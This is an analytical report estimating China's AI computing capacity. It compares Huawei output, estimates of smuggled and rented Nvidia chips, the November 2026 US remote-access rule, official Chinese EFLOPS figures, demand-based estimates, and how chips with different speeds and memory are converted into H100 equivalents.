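Huang's claim holds if he was counting dies. The Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2025 contain about 1.5 million dies, and those shipped in 2024 bring the total to about 2 million. The claim also holds if he meant all Chinese designers together, which had sold about 2.4 million AI chips by ChinaTalk's count.

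Huang's comparison with Anthropic is harder to defend. ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100e of Huawei chips, and another quarter of production would have brought the total to roughly 900,000. Anthropic was probably using 1.19 million H100e several months earlier and was adding more quickly. Huawei may well have been ahead in number of chips, since an Ascend is equivalent to only about a third to three-quarters of an H100.

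## How much compute reaches China through smuggling and foreign clouds?

China has 1.36 million H100e of compute from chips it bought legally or designed itself, not counting smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide about 1.48 million H100e, so they may supply more compute than legal purchases and Chinese designs. The estimates for smuggled and rented chips are much less certain, though, because smugglers hide their shipments and cloud companies don't say who their customers are.

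### Cases of missing chips

ChinaTalk starts its count of smuggled chips in 2024 because, until late 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy chips nearly as good as the best ones. The incentive to smuggle grew again in April 2025, when the United States stopped sales of the H20 to China.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its evidence included news reports, one of them about a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s, and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities some sellers listed implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably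 unreliable.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore estimates the total in two ways, once from cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains (diversion) and once from the market inside China (resale).

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected 12 cases from indictments and news investigations, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the compute. In the larger one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the total did.

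The second case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's checks found about 86,000 at the company's sites, and Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 (111,000 H100e) as possibly diverted. Nobody has proved that they went to China. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, Malaysia's prime minister said in November 2026 that there was no indication of Megaspeed moving chips out of the country, though the trade ministry said it had not cleared the company.

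The tally could be too high, because some allegations may be false, or too low, because investigators miss cases. Epoch AI discounts the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures and assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate, which leaves roughly 150,000 H100e at the middle of its ranges. It then divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Its median guess for that share is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

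| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Total implied by 150,000 H100e of known cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about detection can explain almost the entire width of the interval. That guess is imprecise, with a range of 10 to 80% in the report's main text and 10 to 60% in a note.

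### How a Monte Carlo estimate works

CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI all use Monte Carlo simulation, a way of calculating with uncertain numbers. Epoch AI's resale estimate is roughly the number of sellers in China multiplied by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that there were probably between 38 and 150 sellers, and that a seller handled between 204 and 12,000 chips.

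A computer picks a value at random from each range, with values near the middle coming up more often, and multiplies them. One pass might pick 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, for a total of 120,000 chips. The next might pick 120 sellers with 5,000 chips each, for 600,000. After many passes (ChinaTalk used 200,000), the middle result is the median, and the central 90% of results form the 90% interval. Epoch AI's actual model also lets sellers differ from one another and adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own imports.

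Running more passes smooths the curve but adds no evidence. Multiplying uncertain numbers produces a long tail of very high results, because some passes draw high values for both sellers and volume. This is why the resale estimate, with a median of 700,000 H100e, has an upper end of 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion. Its final figure is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than the one for resale, partly because an extreme draw from one estimate is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. That is reasonable if the two estimates' errors are independent, but some of the same cases probably appear in both.

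| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total through 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (136,000 chips) | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on CNAS's. ChinaTalk also counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e, whereas Epoch AI's conversion treats about a third of them as older A100s, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is higher mainly because it thinks more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e.

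### How far one case moves the total

Before news of the Supermicro case broke, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. ChinaTalk then raised the low end of its range, and the median rose 30% to 312,000, although the number of chips in China had not changed.

In November 2026, The Information, a technology news site, alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. That is more chips than in all 12 of Epoch AI's cases combined. Reuters could not verify the allegation. Megaspeed's known imports between 2022 and 2025 totaled $4.6 billion, according to C4ADS (2026), a group that traces illicit trade, so the alleged $7.5 billion must include either many chips supplied by other companies or resale mark-ups.

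Even if the allegation is true, the evidence doesn't show how much it should raise the estimates. A model that assumes investigators find a quarter of all smuggled chips adds four chips to the total for every new one they find. But a big discovery could mean that investigators find more than a quarter, in which case the estimate had already counted many of the newly found chips as undetected smuggling.

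Smuggled chips may also be hard to keep working. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of them, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

### Malaysia's missing exports

Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

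Smuggling would produce a gap like this. Epoch AI notes that selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, while the exporter has a reason to hide them on the way out. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth about $12 million in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The paperwork described the servers as electric components, so they would not have appeared in the export figures for servers.

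At the price per H100e implied by the Supermicro case, about $18,000, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e. If the Chinese figures record black-market prices, which Epoch AI says can be 1.5 to 2 times higher, it would equal only 90,000 to 120,000. Both figures are well below Epoch AI's median of 660,000, but the check covers only one route and only declared imports.

There are innocent explanations for part of the gap as well:

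- China attributes an import to the country that made the goods, while an exporting country generally records where it is sending them. A server that a Malaysian factory sells to a Singaporean warehouse, which then sells it to China, is a Malaysian import in China's figures and an export to Singapore in Malaysia's.
- Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may never enter Malaysia's export statistics.
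- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values don't. This could explain only a small part of the difference.
- The customs category covers ordinary servers as well as those with AI chips.

The timing also slightly weakens the smuggling explanation. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips only in July 2025, so for most of the two years exporters had less reason to mislabel them to Malaysian customs, even though American rules already barred the shipments. Large server flows can also be legitimate. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.9 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year. As Tom's Hardware observed, this could reflect either a boom in Malaysian data centres or a route for smuggling, and it probably reflects some of both.

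### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Many of those servers stay in Malaysia and work for Chinese customers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 37,000 H100e. Customers reserve much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years.

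ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100e in this way, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its simulation adds up ranges for the known clusters, then multiplies the sum to allow for clusters that nobody has found. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle. The ranges for sites in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia are based on tender documents and news reports. Southeast Asia contributes the most to the total.

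Cassia King set wider limits. As King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, explains, the lower figure of 670,000 H100e covers what journalists and companies have reported. The upper figure of 9 million is everything on the world market that China could rent in principle:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| After removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips | 16 million |
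| After removing chips that American frontier developers use | 11 million |
| After sorting out Nvidia's remaining unnamed customers | 9 million |

Reaching 9 million would mean that Chinese companies rented every available chip. King thinks the true figure is probably closer to 670,000, if the reports are accurate. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times. If every provider kept to that limit, China could rent at most about 4.4 million H100e.

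Electricity gives another rough check on the total. The Straits Times cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, 0.7 gigawatts would run about 640,000 H100e. The real number for Malaysia is probably lower, because some of that capacity must run ordinary websites and software, but it is still consistent with a total of 670,000 to 1 million H100e across all countries.

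### Why nobody has a better number

Cloud providers know how much they bill each customer, so they could easily narrow these ranges. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say. King knows of no provider that gives the figure to the US government either. Malaysian rules don't require data centres to disclose their end users. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, but the proposal never took effect.

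Public data on chip ownership doesn't show how much compute Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, counts chips that ByteDance rents from Oracle as Oracle's.

The smuggling and rental estimates can also overlap. Megaspeed bought chips for data centres in Malaysia, and The Information accuses Megaspeed's network of sending chips to China and renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. A chip that investigators presume missing may appear in both totals if it is actually in a Malaysian data centre.

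### Can rented chips train a model?

ChinaTalk doubts that they can do so at large scale, because of latency, the delay as signals travel between China and the foreign data centre. A commenter objected that latency shouldn't prevent training, and said Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle.

A developer in China can train a model in a foreign data centre because the fast links that training needs are all inside the data centre. The developer only has to send the training data, issue instructions and collect the finished model. DeepSeek-V3's training data was 14.8 trillion tokens, which at roughly four bytes of text each comes to about 60 terabytes and would fit on a few large hard drives. The finished model takes up about a terabyte.

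In March 2025, a group of Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data to train models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). Carnegie's account of Alibaba and ByteDance also implies that distance didn't stop either company. The rented chips are spread over many providers and countries, so latency would matter if a developer tried to split one training run between distant sites.

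Data restrictions probably affect pre-training less than work that uses Chinese users' conversations. Much of the text used for pre-training is public, but a company may not be able to send those conversations abroad.

### The American rule of November 2026

Until recently, renting computing capacity appeared to be lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that providing it was a service and not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a "red flag" for military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But it did not prohibit the practice in general.

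On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips in the same way as exports. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

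On 16 November BIS released an interim final rule, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes in detail. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. With 760 H100s, a developer would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

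The rule also applies to chips already installed. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date to get a licence, or until about 17 February 2027 if it took effect on 19 November as scheduled. The rental estimates from the spring may therefore still be roughly right for December 2026, but they could soon be outdated, depending on how many licences BIS grants. BIS has exempted chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see.

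Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that files monthly reports. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to the four Asian countries, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

Lawyers dispute BIS's claim that supplying compute to Chinese companies from third countries has been illegal since 2023, when BIS barred exports "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. A court challenge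 could therefore depend on whether BIS can regulate remote access at all without the bill.

If the rule survives, it should produce better data, though none of it has to be public. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who ultimately owns those customers. The monthly reports must list the number of chips, their performance and their destination. According to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, a bill that two senators introduced in August 2026 would require the secretaries of commerce and state to submit an assessment of China's AI capabilities, including its computing capacity, every year for three years. The assessment would be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

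## Do official statistics and demand estimates agree with the chip counts?

ChinaTalk's count of legal, domestic, smuggled and rented chips is about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of these are in China and the rest in foreign data centres. Two other sources don't depend on tracking chips. The Chinese government publishes a national total for AI computing capacity, and a second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, estimates how many chips China would need for the AI work it does.

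### The government's total

The government calls this capacity "intelligent computing power", to distinguish it from the capacity of ordinary servers, and reports it in EFLOPS. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) reports that a vice-minister of industry put it at 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. The newest figure, in Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026), is 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September 2026.

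Dividing by the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 989 trillion operations per second or 0.989 PFLOP/s, turns these totals into H100s. For June 2025:

788,000 PFLOP/s ÷ 0.989 PFLOP/s ≈ 797,000 H100s

| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
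| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

ChinaTalk published its count in April 2026, so the closest official figure is March's 1.9 million. A Chinese total should not include chips in Malaysia, so this figure corresponds to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million chips inside China, not to its 2.8 million. The two are very close, given that one comes from Chinese officials and the other from American sales data and guesses about smuggling.

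### What the conversion assumes

The conversion is valid only if the official totals are in 16-bit operations. CGTN (2026) labels the March 2026 total as 16-bit, and Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, does the same for June 2025. But the transcript of the industry ministry's July 2026 press conference in China Electronics News (2026) gives no number format. If the totals were in 8-bit operations, the March figure would equal only 0.95 million H100s. The totals can't be in 32-bit operations, because an H100 does only about 67 trillion of those per second, so China would have the equivalent of 28 million H100s, more than the world's stock.

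A chip can also have two peak speeds in the same number format. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. This report uses the ordinary, or dense, speed of 989 trillion. If Chinese operators reported the sparse speed of their Nvidia chips, those chips would count double.

The totals must also describe installed chips, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In late December 2025, the government's platform for directly monitoring data centres could monitor 857,000 PFLOP/s, which was 54% of the year-end total (Gao 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). By March 2026 the platform covered about 72%. The rest of the total presumably comes from reports by operators and local governments, which may include capacity that isn't running yet.

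Counting shipped hardware instead of data centres can also give a very different total. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, did both for 2023 in its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025). It found 230 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds in data centres, and 435 EFLOPS in the equipment shipped over six years.

### A break in the series

Older official figures are inconsistent with newer ones. The industry ministry put intelligent computing power at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), and at 748 EFLOPS one quarter later, according to Digital China Summit (2025). China's AI capacity can't have grown eightfold in three months, so the ministry must have changed what or how it counted. The market research firm IDC had already estimated 725 EFLOPS for 2024, as Gu reported, so the ministry may have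 adopted a similar method.

The official total also rose surprisingly fast in the second half of 2025, by about 810,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) in six months. Huawei shipped roughly 550,000 H100e in all of 2025, and smuggled chips add 310,000 to 480,000, depending on the estimate. Data centres may have switched on chips they received earlier, but wider reporting could also explain part of the rise. The total grew by another million H100e from January to September 2026. That is somewhat faster than the chip counts suggest, since Huawei's expected output and the H200s that Beijing let in come to about 0.9 to 1 million H100e for the whole year.

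Private estimates for the end of 2025 are lower than the government's. IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, an increase of 87.9%, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. This implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan had forecast 875 EFLOPS for 2025, according to a Hong Kong listing document from HKEX (2026). At 16-bit speed, these two estimates and the government's figure are equivalent to between 0.9 and 1.6 million H100s.

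CAICT's hardware count for June 2025 almost exactly matches the ministry's, but the agreement may be a coincidence. etnet's *【ＡＩ】信通院：截至去年6月中國計算設備算力總規模佔全球約兩成* (2026) reports CAICT's count as 782 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power, compared with the ministry's 788. The same CAICT study puts the whole world at 3,846 EFLOPS, or 3.9 million H100s at 16-bit speed. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100e half a year later, which implies over 9 million in mid-2025 even if the total was growing 2.5-fold a year. CAICT was therefore either using a different unit or missing most of the world's chips.

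### Why "6,000 times" compares unlike things

A South China Morning Post article acknowledged that the ministry's April 2026 figure of 1,882 EFLOPS and the Chinese computing power on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, "are not directly comparable". It still reported that the ministry's figure was more than 6,000 times the Top500 one, and suggested that China might have what The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) called a "dark pool" of compute.

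The Top500 and the official total differ in at least three ways. The Top500 uses 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and which is much slower than the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. It ranks machines by their measured speed in solving a large set of linear equations, whereas the official total adds up capacity and probably uses rated speeds. It also includes only machines that their owners choose to submit. China had stopped submitting its best ones, according to Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list.

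The article adjusted for the first difference and got 120 to 230 exaflops, still hundreds of times the Top500 figure. But the gap between AI data centres and supercomputers is large everywhere. Epoch AI's count of 15 million H100e is about 14,800 exaflops at 16-bit precision. All 500 machines on the November 2026 list total 19.57 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), so the worldwide ratio is around 760.

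The Chinese ratio has since fallen sharply because of one machine. In June 2026, China entered LineShine, a 2.198-exaflop supercomputer in Shenzhen, which took first place on the list. Even the larger September total is less than 1,200 times LineShine's speed alone. The earlier ratio mostly reflected how few Chinese supercomputers were on the list.

### Estimating compute from the work it does

Corvino made his estimate from the uses of AI in China, without seeing the supply count. For inference, he estimated how many H100e each use would keep busy around the clock. Business customers who build AI into their own software account for the most, about 50,000 H100e. He based this figure on OpenAI's report that around 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, these customers would need at least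 41,000 H100e. He then added other American suppliers and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the American level.

Some 300 million casual users who send a few short queries a day would keep only about 1,000 H100e busy. Recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos, account for 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses account for 45,000, though Corvino is least confident in this figure.

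For training, he started from DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours and multiplied them by 1.5, because he thinks Chinese developers understate their compute. He then estimated the runs of five large developers, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military bodies, and added video models, self-driving simulations and research. His total is 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that training chips work for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours each.

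| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inference running at any moment | Sum over all uses | 237,000 |
| Chips deployed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips for training | 298 million hours ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| Smallest possible installed base | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 |
| Total stock | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 55% accounts for low demand at night and spare capacity kept for busy periods. The 20% is fleet utilisation, the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. It is low because many chips are in transit, in reserve or in data centres that are still starting up.

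Corvino's training estimate may be too low. A developer that trains one 10²⁶ FLOP model a year and does the research behind it needs about 310 to 730 million chip-hours, more than he allows for all of China. Either no Chinese developer was working at that scale or he left out a lot of research.

### The result depends mostly on fleet utilisation

The demand and supply estimates both come to 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk presents this match as a sign that they are on the right track, though it adds that both could be wrong. But Corvino took the 20% used in the demand estimate from conversations and other people's estimates, and he considers anything from 10 to 30% plausible. At 10% the demand estimate would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Almost any supply count would have fallen within this range.

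The last step also divides the wrong number if fleet utilisation is the share of chips that are working. It should divide the number of working chips, but the 558,000 already includes idle ones, both inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. Training uses 298 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to 34,000 chips working all the time. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives 271,000 working chips.

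| Fleet utilisation | Corvino's calculation | Starting from working chips only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

With this correction, the central estimate is half the supply count. Rented chips further complicate the comparison because they make up more than a third of the supply count, but China hasn't bought them, and the companies renting them have good reason to keep them in use.

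Official data on token use suggest the opposite. Chinese users and companies consumed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the Fujian government (2026). At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would require 7.3 million H100e, which is 31 times his figure for all inference and more than China can have. His rate is probably far too low for this mix, since most of the tokens are likely to be input tokens, which take much less compute than output tokens. But Corvino used the same rate to estimate business demand, so that estimate could be too high.

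He also calculated that China would need about 11 million H100e if inference demand grew fivefold in 2026 while fleet utilisation stayed at 20%. Companies would be more likely to use their existing chips harder, so a fleet utilisation figure from spring 2026 may already be out of date.

### Idle data centres

Installed chips that nobody is using are compute China already has and could put to work, unlike the powered but empty buildings that Huang called "ghost datacenters."

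In June 2026, 71.4% of the space in China's data-centre racks was in use, according to official figures in CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026). China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, so roughly 3.9 million may have been empty. This supports Huang, although the figures cover ordinary data centres as well as those for AI. They also don't measure how hard the chips are working, because a rack full of idle servers still counts as occupied. Usage varies by province, and only seven provinces had more than 75% of their space in use, according to CAICT figures that UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) reported in September 2026.

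There is less evidence about idle chips, and most of it gives no figures. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) found that use of AI computing centres varied widely and singled out those built by local governments and state-owned companies. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports that data centres were idle under a national programme to move computing to western China, and that operators were struggling to sell their capacity. Official policy contributes to the idle capacity. According to Tao, the central government encourages local governments to build "moderately ahead" of demand, and some provinces subsidise up to half the electricity costs of large data centres that use Chinese chips.

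Other reports describe a shortage. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告* (September 2025) said the gap between demand and supply was widening. Huawei's unmet demand in 2026 and the long reservations in Southeast Asia also point to a shortage.

Some chips can sit idle during a shortage because one chip can't always replace another. CAICT says pre-training a large model needs a high-end cluster of 10,000 accelerators, while smaller centres are suitable only for adjusting finished models, training small ones or inference. Corvino similarly thinks China may have ample compute for inference but too few of its best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training. By June 2026, China had 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 accelerators each, according to CCTV News. Together they hold at least 520,000 accelerators, but the ministry did not say which chips they are or how heavily the centres are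 used.

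## Can different AI chips be added into one total?

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e combines H20s, which do arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed, and smuggled Blackwells, which are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The conversion adjusts for peak 8-bit speed but not for memory or the links between chips, which matter more than arithmetic speed for some jobs.

### Six chips on paper

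The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. Most figures for the H100, B300 and 910C come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The Ascend 950 figures come from Epoch AI's study of Huawei, and the H20 and H200 figures come from Nvidia's specifications. The B300's 8-bit speed and the 950's 16-bit speed are based on the usual rule that halving the bits doubles the speed. Link speeds are for one direction, while Nvidia advertises the sum of both.

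| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links (TB/s) | Power (W) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 96 | 4.0 | 0.45 | 400 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.3 | 0.45 | 700 | 1 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 0.45 | 700 | 1 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 1,200 | 2.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | no native 8-bit floating-point format | none | 128 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 700 | 0.76 |
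| Ascend 950PR | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 | – | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 | – | 0.5 |

How Huawei's 950DT compares with Nvidia's B300 depends on the measure. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits and 5 times as fast at 8 bits, but it has only twice the memory and twice the memory bandwidth, and its links are slightly slower. The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

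The 4-bit column also shows how much a chip's rating in H100s depends on the number format. A Hopper chip such as the H100 can run a 4-bit model, but no faster than an 8-bit one. If researchers compared chips at 4 bits, a B300 would count as 6.8 H100s instead of 2.5, and an Ascend 950 as one H100 instead of half.

### Which job each limit affects

Arithmetic speed matters most when a chip can use each number it reads from memory in many calculations. This happens in training and in prefill, the stage of inference when the model processes the user's text, because the chip handles many tokens together and can use each parameter it reads for all of them. H100e is a reasonable measure for these jobs as long as the links between chips are fast enough.

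Decode, when the model writes its answer, is different because the model produces one token at a time, and the chips have to read its active parameters again for each one. If a model has 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, and each takes up one byte (8 bits), the chips have to read 37 GB and do about 74 billion operations to write one token for one user.

| Chip | Tokens per second that memory allows | Tokens per second that arithmetic allows |
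|---|---|---|
| H20 | 108 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 89 | 26,700 |

With a single user, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is faster than the H100. Companies therefore serve many users at once, so that each time the chip reads the model's parameters, it produces a token for every user. By this simple calculation, an H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and an H100 at about 300. In practice it takes more users to reach that limit, because the chip must also reread a stored record of each conversation (the cache) for every token. Memory bandwidth matters more as conversations get longer.

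Nvidia's H100 and H200 each count as one H100e because they have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times the H100's output on a model with 70 billion parameters.

Memory size determines how many chips a model needs and how many conversations those chips can keep in progress. According to Wing VC, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs about 1,053 GB at 16-bit precision. A server with eight H100s holds 640 GB, so the operator has to compress the model or split it between servers. Eight H200s can hold the whole model uncompressed.

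The links between chips matter when chips share one job. In training, many chips work on different pieces of text and then combine their results before the next step, so they all wait for the slowest exchange. A model too large for one chip also has to pass intermediate results between chips while it answers users. Researchers who model inference speed consider several hardware limits together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, uses arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency to work out what it costs to answer each user faster. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) describes hardware by its compute, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and synchronisation delay between chips.

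### The H20 is worth more than 0.15 for running models

The H20 does far less arithmetic than the H100 but has about 1.2 times the memory and memory bandwidth. China's roughly 1.5 million H20s therefore count as 224,000 H100e by arithmetic speed, but as about 1.8 million H100s by memory bandwidth.

The higher figure overstates the value of H20s, because an H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed with far fewer users than an H100 does. The lower figure understates their value for decode, and large Chinese companies evidently agreed. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed large orders for H20s before the American licence requirement of April 2025 froze those orders.

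For training, counting an H20 as 0.15 of an H100 is about right, and may be too high. A 10²⁶ FLOP run that takes 90 days on 32,500 H100s would need about 217,000 H20s to finish in the same time at the same utilisation. Spreading the run over nearly seven times as many chips would add communication between them, so utilisation would probably be lower.

### One forecast, two totals

How chips are weighted can more than double a total. In Erich Grunewald's forecast for 2026, the same purchases are equivalent to 320,000 B300s when weighted by their usefulness for training and 670,000 when weighted by their usefulness for running models.

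The main reason is probably that the H200s and Ascends in his forecast are closer to a B300 in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. An H200 has 40% of the B300's 8-bit speed but 60% of its bandwidth, and an Ascend 950DT has 20% of the speed but 50% of the bandwidth.

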